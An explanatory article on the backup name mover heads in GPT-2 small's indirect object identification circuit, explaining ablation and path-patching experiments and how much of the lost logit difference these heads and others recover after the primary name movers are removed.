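# Backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small's indirect object identification circuit

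## How does GPT-2 small normally pick the right name?

Backup name mover heads are eight small components of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They copy a name to the model's output when researchers disable the components that normally do so. This copying is the last step of indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model does this, from the words of the prompt to the predicted name. They proposed a subset of the model's components, the IOI circuit, as the explanation. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its internals. GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but its IOI circuit is still the most common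 benchmark for methods that locate a behaviour inside a model, according to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026).

### The task and its score

In the example, Mary is the indirect object (IO) and occurs once. John is the subject (S) and occurs twice, first after "and" (S1) and then before "gave" (S2). The final "to" is END, the position where the model predicts the next word. A simple rule that gives the right answer is to list the names so far, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

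Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". They drew the names at random from 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a short list of common words. Each template comes in two orders, one with the subject's name first and one with the indirect object's name first, so a model cannot succeed by always picking the first name or always picking the second.

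For every word in its vocabulary, the model computes a logit, a raw score that a later step converts into a probability. The logit difference is the logit of IO minus the logit of S, averaged over prompts. It was 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and IO had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" (the exponential of 3.56). The average probability of IO was only 49%, since "gave a drink to" can also be followed by other words, such as "the". Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* explains that the difference is used because it cancels out whatever makes the model predict a name at all, leaving only the choice between the two names.

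### What happens inside the model

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. The example has 14 tokens, made up of 13 words and a comma. Every name, place and object in the dataset is a single token.

At each token position, the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. It starts as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for the token's position in the text, then passes through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, 144 in the whole model, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. Every head and MLP reads the stream and adds its output to it. For this reason, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the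 stream as a communication channel. Whatever an early layer writes stays available to every later layer unless some component cancels it.

Only attention heads move information between positions, so the model needs them to predict "Mary" at "to", twelve tokens after the name appears. A head working at END computes a query, a vector of 64 numbers, from the stream there. It computes a key of the same length from the stream at each position up to END. The dot product of the query with a key gives that position a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. A head attends to "Mary" from END when the weight on that position is large. The head also computes a value vector at each position, averages the values using the weights, and maps the average back to 768 numbers, which it adds to the stream at END.

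Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head performs two separable operations. Its queries and keys determine where it attends, and its value and output matrices, whose product is the OV matrix, determine what it copies from there. A head's attention can therefore shift from one name to another while its OV matrix stays the same.

Before any head, MLP or final readout uses the stream, layer normalization rescales it: subtract the mean of the vector's entries, divide by their standard deviation, then apply a learned scale and shift. At the end of the model an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the normalized stream at END into logits. Because every component only adds to the stream, its final state at END is a plain sum (leaving out constant bias terms),

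$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{i,j} h_{i,j} + \sum_i m_i ,$$

where $x_0$ is the starting vector, $h_{i,j}$ the output of head $j$ in layer $i$, and $m_i$ the output of the MLP in layer $i$. Layers and heads count from zero, so head 9.9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer. The logit difference on one prompt is the dot product of the normalized $x_{\text{final}}$ with $W_U[\text{IO}] - W_U[\text{S}]$, the direction that separates the two names. Each head thus has its own share of the result, its direct contribution. The split is exact only if one holds the divisor in the last normalization fixed, since that divisor depends on the whole sum.

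### Removing a head and patching a path

To learn what a head does, researchers remove its output and measure how the logit difference changes. The crudest knockout sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes the information that varies among those prompts while keeping what they all share.

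For the knockout, Wang and colleagues averaged activations over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". These ABC prompts keep the grammar of the IOI prompts but repeat no name. An average over IOI prompts would remove the particular names but keep the information that some name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues averaged within each template so that a verb's position was never mixed with a noun's. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that no actual input produces the averaged activation, and in their own measurements they swapped in a head's output from one ABC prompt at a time.

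Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, is more selective. It changes what a head sends to one chosen receiver and holds the other heads still in between. To measure the effect of head 9.9 on the logits:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on its ABC counterpart, and store the output of every head in both runs.
2. Prepare another run on the original prompt. Give 9.9 its output from the ABC run, and freeze every other head at its stored output from the original run.
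3. Carry out this run, letting the MLPs and layer normalizations recompute.
4. Save the value that arrives at the receiver, here the final residual stream at END.
5. Run the original prompt once more with the saved value in the receiver's place, let everything after the receiver recompute, and compare the logit difference with the original one.

Wang and colleagues averaged the outcome over more than 200 pairs of prompts. The receiver can also be the query, key or value of a later head. The last run then measures how much the first head matters through that input.

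With the logits as receiver, path patching measures a direct effect, because the freezing in step 2 blocks every route from 9.9 through another head. An ordinary knockout freezes nothing, so the heads in layers 10 and 11 read a stream without 9.9's output and change their own outputs in response. The knockout therefore measures the total effect. Suppose a head contributes 1.0 to the logit difference directly, and removing it makes later heads contribute 0.7 more. Path patching then finds a drop of 1.0 and the knockout a drop of 0.3. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) defines the indirect effect as the total minus the direct, so here it is −0.7. That paper also uses a stricter direct effect than Wang and colleagues, whose version lets later MLPs respond. It prevents this by exchanging the component's output just before the final normalization.

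Head 9.9's total effect depends heavily on the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced its output on IOI prompts with its output on ABC prompts, and the logit difference fell by only 0.29. When they instead put its IOI output into a run on the ABC prompt, the logit difference rose by 2.58, more than for any other head. Both experiments used the same head and the same pairs of prompts, so the gap comes from how the head's output combines with what the other components are doing.

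### How the circuit finds "Mary"

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the logits, using path patching at each stage to find the heads that fed into those they had already found. The model computes in the opposite order, starting at the second "John". The circuit has 18 heads in six classes, excluding the eight backup heads.

| Class | Heads | Position | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
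| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | marks the name as a repeat and records where it stood before |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | records that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | same as the duplicate token heads, by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | second "John" | turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
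| Primary name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |

The circuit detects the repetition in two ways. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" directly to the first. In the other route, a previous token head stores information about the first "John" on the following token, "went", and an induction head at the second "John" uses that information to find "went". Induction heads usually continue a repeated sequence by predicting that whatever followed the first "John" will also follow the second. In this circuit, their output points to the earlier position instead. Wang and colleagues say they skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time, and that heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurrier attention patterns than the rest.

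S-inhibition heads carry the result to END. From there, they put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John", and their output at END feeds into the queries of the name movers. When Wang and colleagues patched this path for all four heads at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The signal has two parts, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. To separate them, Wang and colleagues took the S-inhibition outputs from altered prompts and patched them into the original. Take the outputs from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The name to avoid is still John, but the position to avoid is now the one where "Mary" stands in the original sentence. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so on average the model now preferred the wrong name. Keeping the position right and randomizing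 the name cost much less, leaving 2.45. With both parts inverted the result was −3.16. A simple sum fits all six combinations that they tried, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}} ,$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, a random or the inverted name. Position counts for more than twice as much as identity. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) puts the main part of the signal into words as an instruction not to attend to the first, or the second, name in the opening clause. The position part originates in the duplicate token and induction heads: altering it in their outputs produced at least 88% of the drop that came from altering it in the S-inhibition heads, whereas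 changing the repeated name and keeping its position produced less than 8%.

With attention to "John" reduced, the three primary name movers attend to "Mary" and copy her name into the stream at END. When Wang and colleagues patched each head's direct path to the logits in turn, these three mattered most. Their average attention to IO was 0.59. A head can attend to a word and write something unrelated, so Wang and colleagues also tested for copying. They compared, prompt by prompt, how much a head attended to a name with how far its output pointed towards that name's logit, and found correlations above 0.81.

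They also tested copying outside the task. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, and applied the final normalization and the unembedding. This simulates a head that attends only to that name. The copy score is the share of 1,000 such trials in which the name is among the five highest logits. All three primary name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. The correlations show that the heads write much the same thing on real prompts as in this simulation, so the evidence for copying is strong.

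Negative name movers look almost identical to name movers on these tests, but with the sign reversed. They attend to "Mary" and lower her logit, and their copy score, computed with the negative of the OV matrix, is 98%, against 12% for an average head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that swapping in the ABC output of 10.7 alone raised the logit difference by 1.25, and that doing so for 11.10 raised it by 0.83. Wang and colleagues guessed that such heads hedge the model's predictions against confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later found a general mechanism in 10.7. If earlier components already predict a word that occurs in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", this makes a second "love" less likely and "war" more likely. In an IOI prompt, the name movers promote the right answer,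 so the same mechanism lowers its logit.

To test the whole account, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit. The 26 remaining heads, including the backups, kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, falling 0.46 short. The MLPs were left running in this test. Knocking out all of them except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, although removing any one of the later MLPs had little effect. Wang and colleagues did not work out what the MLPs contribute.

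If the circuit works by discarding the repeated name, GPT-2 small should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", before the subject's name comes up again. The logit difference dropped to 1.23, and the model ranked the subject's name above the indirect object's 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about the subject instead, the logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64.

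## How were the backup heads found, and what does each one do?

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether their search had missed anything. Every class in the circuit has at least two heads that do much the same thing, so there could well be more name movers than the three they had found. They doubted that training would produce perfect duplicates, but heads that differ on ordinary text can easily look alike on a single kind of sentence.

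### The knockout and the second search

To look for name mover heads they had missed, the researchers mean-ablated 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together. The logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18, much less than one would expect after removing the heads that copy "Mary" to the output.

Other components were evidently still pushing the output toward "Mary" over "John". To find them, Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching experiment on the model without its primary name mover heads, with the logits as receiver. If patching a head caused a large drop in the logit difference, that head's output was directly supporting the answer in the primary heads' absence.

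Several heads whose direct effect had been slightly positive in the intact model were now the main contributors. The negative name movers' effects had become less negative, and the effect of head 10.7 was even positive. Wang and colleagues did not establish the cause, but guessed that dropout, a training method that disables random parts of the network, had made the model robust to missing parts.

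The original search did not pick out these heads because path patching measures a head's direct effect in one particular state of the model, and their effects were small when the model was intact. More prompts would not have helped. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits and succeeds if either of them works. A researcher who finds only one circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly and still miss half of the mechanism. The researcher would discover the other half only by removing the known circuit and seeing that the model still succeeds.

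For this reason they ask more of a circuit than that it match the full model. Write $F(M)$ for the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ for that of the circuit. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the quantity

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, so that the circuit and the model still agree after losing the same heads. They call this condition completeness. They compared their circuit with a smaller one that had no backup heads, no negative name movers, and only two heads each of the induction and duplicate token classes. The smaller circuit matched the intact model about as well as the 26-head circuit did. After knockouts of whole classes, however, the full model kept a much higher logit difference than the smaller circuit. The case for including the backup heads therefore rests on how the model behaves under damage. Matching the intact model does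 not require them.

*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) repeats the group experiment but replaces each ablated head's output with that head's mean over IOI prompts from the same template, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC prompts. Ablating the eight backups again does little damage while the primaries are in place and much more once the primaries are gone. This is good evidence about the eight heads as a group, but it cannot show whether all eight take part.

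### Why there are eight

The number of backup heads depends on a cut-off. In their main text, Wang and colleagues describe the backups as the eight heads with the highest direct influence on the logit difference after the knockout. In their appendix, they report that the heads with a positive effect in the second run also included S-inhibition heads. They excluded every head that already belonged to another class and kept the eight others whose effect exceeded 2%, which is about 0.07 if that percentage is a share of the intact model's logit difference. They call the choice arbitrary and say the exact selection makes no significant difference to the circuit's behaviour.

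Heads other than the eight backup name movers also support the answer after the knockout. The S-inhibition heads were already in the circuit because they affect the name movers' attention, but path patching to the logits blocks that route. Their effect in the second run must come from what they write at END, either directly or through the later MLPs. Head 10.7 also had a positive effect after the knockout, but it is still classed as a negative name mover because that was its role in the intact model.

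The cut-off also applies to the size of a head's effect after the knockout, not to how much it grew. A head that contributes 0.10 both before and after the knockout would make the list without making up any of the loss, while one that rises from −0.30 to 0.05 would be left out even though it makes up 0.35.

Wang and colleagues checked that each of the eight matters under some condition. A circuit passes their minimality test if every head $v$ in it has some set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ after $K$ noticeably changes the logit difference. For most of the backups, they removed the primaries first and then the backups one by one. The changes were modest, from 0.42 for 11.2 down to 0.12 for 10.1, and would probably differ if the backups were removed in another order. For heads 9.0 and 11.9, they had to remove all the other name movers first, including the negative ones, and even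 then removing either head changed the logit difference by only 0.04, about 1% of its original value.

Later work has mostly used the list unchanged. Wang and colleagues listed 26 heads in the circuit in their 2022 version, and 28 in the abstract of the version published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023. Vaidyanathan and colleagues and *Mechanistic Tomography* nonetheless both use the same eight backup heads.

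### What each head does in the intact model

Wang and colleagues examined the eight heads in the intact model the same way they had examined the primary name movers. They looked at where each head attends from END, and at how its output along the two names' logit directions varies with its attention to those names. The eight heads did not all behave alike, and the researchers say they did not study the differences thoroughly.

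Like the primaries, heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 attend to "Mary" and write in the direction that raises her logit relative to John's. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that 10.6 puts 0.29 of its attention on the indirect object in the intact model, about half of the primaries' average, and that its small direct contribution of 0.07 triples when the primaries are removed. These four heads fit the name "backup name mover" best because they already do the primaries' job on a smaller scale.

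Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both names. This makes a name more likely as the next word but does little to favor one name over the other. If a head adds 0.5 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John", both names gain on words such as "the", but the logit difference between them doesn't change. These experiments measure only the logit difference, so they can show almost no effect from a head that contributes substantially to the output.

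Head 11.2 favours the wrong name, attending more to the first "John" than to "Mary" and writing mainly towards "John". When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped in its output from an ABC prompt, the logit difference rose by 0.36. Of the 144 heads, only 9.6 and the two negative name movers did more harm by this measure. The result for 9.6 is surprising because it is a primary name mover. Unlike 11.2, it copies the right name, and its harm shows up only when the later heads are free to respond to its output.

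Head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and, by the description in the appendix, writes negatively. That is, it lowers the logit of the name it attends to. It may seem strange that such a head can stand in for a name mover, but the logit difference has two terms, and a head can raise it by working on either. Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 15.0 and "John" one of 11.5. If 9.7 takes 0.2 off "John", the difference grows from 3.5 to 3.7, although nothing has happened to "Mary". In terms of vectors, let the head write $h = -a\,W_U[\text{S}]$ with $a > 0$. Leaving out the final normalization, its direct contribution is

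$$h \cdot (W_U[\text{IO}] - W_U[\text{S}]) = a\left(\lVert W_U[\text{S}]\rVert^2 - W_U[\text{S}] \cdot W_U[\text{IO}]\right).$$

Head 9.7 suppresses "John" rather than moving a name to the output. This raises the logit difference whenever John's unembedding vector has a larger dot product with itself than with Mary's. The negative name movers suppress "Mary" in the same way, which lowers the logit difference.

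In their main text, however, Wang and colleagues say this head seems to track and copy the subjects of clauses, which in an IOI sentence means copying the second "John". That would lower the logit difference, the opposite of what the description in the appendix implies. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who cite the ICLR version, give the appendix's description. The order of the layers separately supports that description.

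### Which heads can respond to the knockout

All 12 heads of a layer read the same residual stream, and their outputs join the stream only afterwards. A head therefore cannot read the output of another head in its own layer, let alone a later one. In the notation introduced earlier, the stream that enters layer 9 is

$$x_9 = x_0 + \sum_{i<9} \Big( \sum_j h_{i,j} + m_i \Big).$$

This sum includes none of the three primaries (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0). Heads 9.0 and 9.7 compute their outputs from $x_9$ alone, so knocking out the primaries cannot change where these two heads attend or what they write on any given prompt.

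One layer further on, the stream has gained the outputs of layer 9:

$$x_{10} = x_9 + \sum_j h_{9,j} + m_9 .$$

The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9, either directly or through the change in layer 9's MLP, but not to the loss of 10.0, which is in their own layer. Only the backups 11.2 and 11.9 come after all three primaries. They can also respond to any change in the layer 10 heads, including the backups there and the negative name mover 10.7.

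*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) leaves heads 9.0 and 9.7 out of its analysis because they are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9. The experiment disturbs 9.6 and 9.9 and measures how the other heads in the circuit respond, but the disturbance can't affect heads in the same layer.

The knockout doesn't change the outputs of 9.0 and 9.7, but changes downstream can alter how much those outputs affect the logits. The divisor in the final normalization depends on the rest of the stream, so the same vector may count for slightly more or less after the knockout. The MLPs from layer 9 onwards also read the stream, and they are recomputed even under path patching. If an experiment leaves the later heads free as well, they can also respond differently to the same vector.

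The two descriptions of head 9.7 conflict, and the appendix is almost certainly right that the head writes against the name it attends to. To get onto the list, a head had to raise the logit difference after the knockout. Head 11.2 favours "John" in the intact model but still qualifies, because it sits late enough for the knockout to change its behaviour. Head 9.7 sits too early for that. If it had copied "John" before the knockout, it would have copied "John" just as strongly afterwards and lowered the logit difference. Later MLPs could reverse the sign of its effect, but there is no evidence that they do.

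### What "backup" means for each head

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's effect twice, over 1,000 pairs of prompts. They replaced the head's output with its output on an ABC prompt, first with the primaries intact and then with the primaries' outputs replaced in the same way. The last two columns of the table give the loss in logit difference, so a positive number means the head helps. The figures with the primaries replaced are sums of values that Vaidyanathan and colleagues published. The attention and output columns describe the intact model, following Wang and colleagues.

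| Head | Attends to | Writes | Primaries it can read | Effect, primaries in place | Effect, primaries removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | "Mary" | towards "Mary" | none | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 9.7 | second "John" | against "John" | none | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 10.1 | "Mary" | towards "Mary" | 9.6, 9.9 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 10.2 | "Mary" and first "John" | towards both | 9.6, 9.9 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 10.6 | "Mary" | towards "Mary" | 9.6, 9.9 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
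| 10.10 | "Mary" | towards "Mary" | 9.6, 9.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 11.2 | mostly first "John" | towards "John" | all three | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 11.9 | "Mary" and first "John" | towards both | all three | 0.05 | 0.11 |

These are total effects, so they can differ from the direct effects that Wang and colleagues used to select the heads. For example, head 9.0 passed a threshold for a positive direct effect, yet removing it raises the logit difference very slightly.

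Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are "backups" only in the sense that they contribute both before and after the primaries are removed. Their rows hardly change, as the layer argument predicts. The small shift for 9.7 is statistically reliable, but it must come from later components processing the head's unchanged output slightly differently.

In other respects, head 9.7 looks more like an S-inhibition head than a backup name mover. The S-inhibition heads also attend from END to the second "John" and make the model less likely to answer "John". Vaidyanathan and colleagues found another similarity when they reversed the experiment, putting a single head's IOI output into a run on the ABC prompt. The S-inhibition heads have a much larger effect when the rest of the model is processing an IOI prompt than an ABC prompt, while the opposite is true of most heads that copy "Mary". Head 9.7 follows the S-inhibition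 pattern, with an effect of 0.34 on the IOI prompt and 0.15 on the ABC prompt. The resemblance is only suggestive, because no experiment so far has traced how much of this effect passes through the attention of later heads.

Heads 10.1 and 10.10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9, but by this measure they barely do. They and 9.0 are three of the four heads that most resemble the primaries. The fourth, 10.6, gains 0.10. The large changes are in 10.2, which had been copying both names, and 11.2, which had been promoting the wrong one. So the heads that look most like name movers in the intact model mostly change little when the primaries are removed.

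A head's total effect can stay steady even if its own output changes. If 10.10 wrote more strongly towards "Mary" after the knockout, for example, a negative name mover in layer 11 might cancel the gain. But the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues also suggests that 10.10's own output is steady. They ran 300 pairs of IOI sentences that were identical except that the two names were swapped, and moved the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from their values on one sentence towards their values on the other. Halfway along, the two heads no longer favour either name. They measured a head's contribution as the drop in logit difference when its own output is replaced with the one from the partner sentence.

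According to linear fits by Ahmad and colleagues, moving the two primaries to that halfway point raises the contribution of 11.2 by 0.13 and that of 10.2 by 0.08. Heads 11.9 and 10.10 gain about 0.02 each, while 10.1 and 10.6 show no reliable change. As in the other experiment, 11.2 and 10.2 respond most and 10.1 hardly responds, but the two experiments disagree about 10.6. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also removed 10.0, which cannot have changed the output of 10.6 because the two heads are in the same layer. It could only have changed how later components process that output. The difference may also come from the replacement prompts, which contain no repeated name in one experiment and the same two names with their positions swapped in the other.

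Two heads outside the list of eight respond in the same way. The contribution of 11.6 rises by 0.06, more than that of four of the six backups that the disturbance can reach. Ahmad and colleagues call it a backup name mover, but Wang and colleagues do not. The contribution of 10.0 rises by 0.05. This head counts as a primary because its direct effect in the intact model is large, but it comes a layer after the other two primaries, 9.6 and 9.9, and can partly make up for their loss. It could not do so in the original experiment because Wang and colleagues knocked out all three together. 10.0 is therefore more of a backup to 9.6 and 9.9 than 10.1 or 10.6 is.

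The position of 10.0 also limits what can happen when it alone fails. Of the eight backups, only 11.2 and 11.9 are then able to respond, along with the negative name mover 11.10 and the last two MLPs. The loss of 9.6 or 9.9 reaches many more components. One would therefore expect the model to make up less of the loss of 10.0, and the single-head results of Vaidyanathan and colleagues are consistent with this:

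| Primary | Gain when added to a run on the ABC prompt | Loss when removed from a run on the IOI prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 2.58 | 0.29 |
| 9.6 | 1.09 | −0.47 |
| 10.0 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

Head 10.0 adds the least to a run on the ABC prompt, but removing it from the IOI run lowers the score the most. Removing 9.6 improves the score. The comparison doesn't cleanly measure compensation, because the rest of the model is processing a different sentence in each column. The backups also don't explain most of the gap. Head 10.7 can read the output of 9.6 and 9.9 but not 10.0, and it lowers the logit of "Mary" less when less of the name reaches it. In the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, its contribution rises by 0.89 as 9.6 and 9.9 lose their signal, seven times the rise for 11.2, the most responsive backup.

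## How much of the lost logit difference do they recover?

When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three primary name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 from the original 3.56. This is the net loss after every later component has reacted, so on its own it doesn't show how much was recovered or how much of the recovery came from the backups. If the primary heads had directly contributed only 0.18, this drop would mean that nothing had made up for them, but if they had contributed 3.5, it would mean that other components had replaced nearly all of their contribution.

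### The bookkeeping

To measure the recovery, one has to know what the ablated heads were contributing. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, subtract the change in the ablated head's direct contribution (DE, for direct effect) from the change in the output:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} .$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word and the ablation removes all of it. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later components have recovered 60% of the loss. If the logit falls by 0.7, the self-repair is −0.2, so later components contribute 0.2 less without the head, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. A self-repair above 0.5 would mean that the logit is higher without the head.

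Rushing and Nanda apply the formula to the logit of the correct next word. The formula works equally well for the logit difference, and for several heads at once if one adds up their direct contributions.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong et al.) measures both required quantities on the IOI task. It sets the outputs of the three primary name mover heads to zero and compares the heads' direct contributions before and after, using four samples of 96 prompts each. The table's last column and the row for everything else are calculated from the paper's figures by subtraction.

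| Source of the logit difference | Intact model | Primaries removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three primaries | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| Eight backups | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |
| Everything else (MLPs, embeddings, constants) | 0.261 | 0.218 | −0.043 |
| Total | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

The logit difference falls by 0.284, or 11%, although the primary heads contributed 2.519. The self-repair is therefore 2.519 − 0.284 = 2.235, which is 89% of the lost contribution. Without repair, the logit difference would have dropped to about 0.06, and the model would have had almost no preference between "Mary" and "John" on average.

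The eight backups' contribution to the logit difference rises by 1.113, which is 44% of what the primaries had contributed and slightly less than half of the total repair. The rest of the repair comes from heads that are not on the list of eight. The third decimal place means little, since the primaries' contribution varied by about 0.17 between samples of prompts, and the backups' contribution after the removal varied by about 0.15. The rough division into halves doesn't depend on such small differences.

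Nearly all of the backup heads' gain must come from six of the eight, because heads 9.0 and 9.7 are too early in the network to respond. Head 10.6's contribution rises by 0.14, about an eighth of the total gain.

### Holding the backups still

A head's direct contribution shows what it writes, but not how much worse the model would do if the head's output had not changed in response to the loss of the primaries. To measure this, Gong and colleagues removed the primaries again and fixed the eight backups' outputs at END to their values from the intact run, so that they could not change in response to the removal.

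The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.09 across the four samples. (The backups' direct contribution in the intact model is also 0.57, by coincidence.) Removing the primaries thus lowers the logit difference by 0.28 when the backups can respond and by about 0.85, a third of its original value, when they cannot. By this measure, the backups' response recovers 23% of the primaries' lost contribution, about half of the 44% from the direct figures.

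The gap arises because later heads can still respond when the backups are frozen. For example, when the backups in layer 10 write less towards "Mary", the negative name mover 11.10 suppresses the "Mary" logit less, which offsets part of the loss. Both percentages are valid, but the direct figure measures how the heads' contributions are divided in the damaged model, while the freezing figure measures how much logit difference the model would lose if the backups stopped responding.

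The freezing test is weaker as evidence that the eight are special. When Gong and colleagues froze random sets of eight heads in the same way, the average loss was 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.37, so the loss of 0.57 from freezing the eight is well within the range of random sets. A gradient-based ranking picked out eight heads, none of them documented backups, and freezing those produced a loss of 1.36. Gong and colleagues therefore warn against reading such losses as shares of the total repair. The losses for different groups need not add up to 2.235, because removing one group changes what the others do.

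### Removing both groups

Holding the backups' outputs fixed leaves their original contributions in place. Zeroing the backups removes those too. Gong and colleagues found that zeroing the three primary heads alone lowered the logit difference by 0.28, zeroing the eight backups alone lowered it by 0.30, and zeroing all eleven heads together lowered it by 1.30.

Removing the eleven heads one at a time gives losses that sum to 0.67, and the paper describes the joint loss as 1.9 times that sum. The losses from removing the two groups separately add up to only 0.58, so the joint loss is 2.2 times their sum. For a random set of the same size, the joint loss was roughly the sum of the single losses.

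With the primaries in place, removing the eight backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30. Once the primaries are gone, removing the backups lowers it by 1.02, from 1.30 to 0.28. The increase of 0.72 is another estimate of how much more the model depends on the backups after losing the primaries, and it equals 29% of the primaries' lost contribution. As expected, it is closer to the freezing result than to the direct figure, because here too the remaining heads can react.

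The same formula gives the size of that reaction. With the primaries removed, the backups contribute 1.68 directly to the logit difference, but removing them too lowers it by only 1.02, because other components make up the remaining 0.66. With all eleven heads removed, the logit difference is still 1.27, about half its original value, and the model gets 71% of the prompts right. Much of the model's capacity to do the task without its main name movers therefore lies outside the eight listed backups.

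### The negative heads' share

Much of the repair from outside the list comes from the two negative name movers, which lower the logit of "Mary" less when the primaries no longer promote her. McDougall and colleagues estimated their share. For each attention head $c$ downstream of the name movers, they measured its direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, $x_c$, and after it, $y_c$. The head's share of the repair is

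$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_{i}(y_i - x_i)} ,$$

where the sum runs over all the downstream heads. The shares of 10.7 and 11.10 add up to 39%.

The other 61% can't be credited to the backup name movers, because the denominator is a net sum in which heads whose contributions fall after the ablation count negatively. For example, if the whole sum is 1.00 and the negative name movers supply 0.39, the remaining 0.61 could consist of 0.80 gained by some heads and 0.19 lost by others. The two groups' shares would then be 80% and −19%.

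The 61% also includes the non-backup heads after the name movers, such as 11.6, which also responded in the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues. It leaves out backup heads 9.0 and 9.7. It may also include name mover 10.0. McDougall and colleagues write that they ablated all three name movers, but the caption of the figure with these results mentions only those in layer 9. If the caption is right, 10.0 was not ablated, and any increase in its contribution is part of the 61%.

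The 39% is nonetheless compatible with the measurements in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, where the heads together gained 2.278 and the eight backups supplied 49% of that. If the negative name movers supplied 39% in that experiment too, the remaining 131 heads would account for 12%, again as a net figure. The backups would then be the largest contributors, followed closely by the negative name movers. This estimate is rough because it combines two experiments that may have used different ablations.

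### Removing the heads one by one

Wang and colleagues published a more detailed set of removals as part of their minimality test, in which the score of a head $v$ is

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| ,$$

where $K$ is the set of heads already removed. For the name movers, they built up $K$ one head at a time, which produces a running record of the circuit's logit difference. All heads outside the circuit stay mean-ablated throughout.

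| Head removed | Logit difference afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.62 | |
| 9.9 | 2.26 | −0.36 |
| 10.0 | 1.91 | −0.35 |
| 9.6 | 2.11 | +0.20 |
| 10.10 | 1.88 | −0.23 |
| 10.6 | 1.65 | −0.23 |
| 10.2 | 1.49 | −0.16 |
| 10.1 | 1.37 | −0.12 |
| 11.2 | 0.95 | −0.42 |
| 9.7 | 0.81 | −0.14 |

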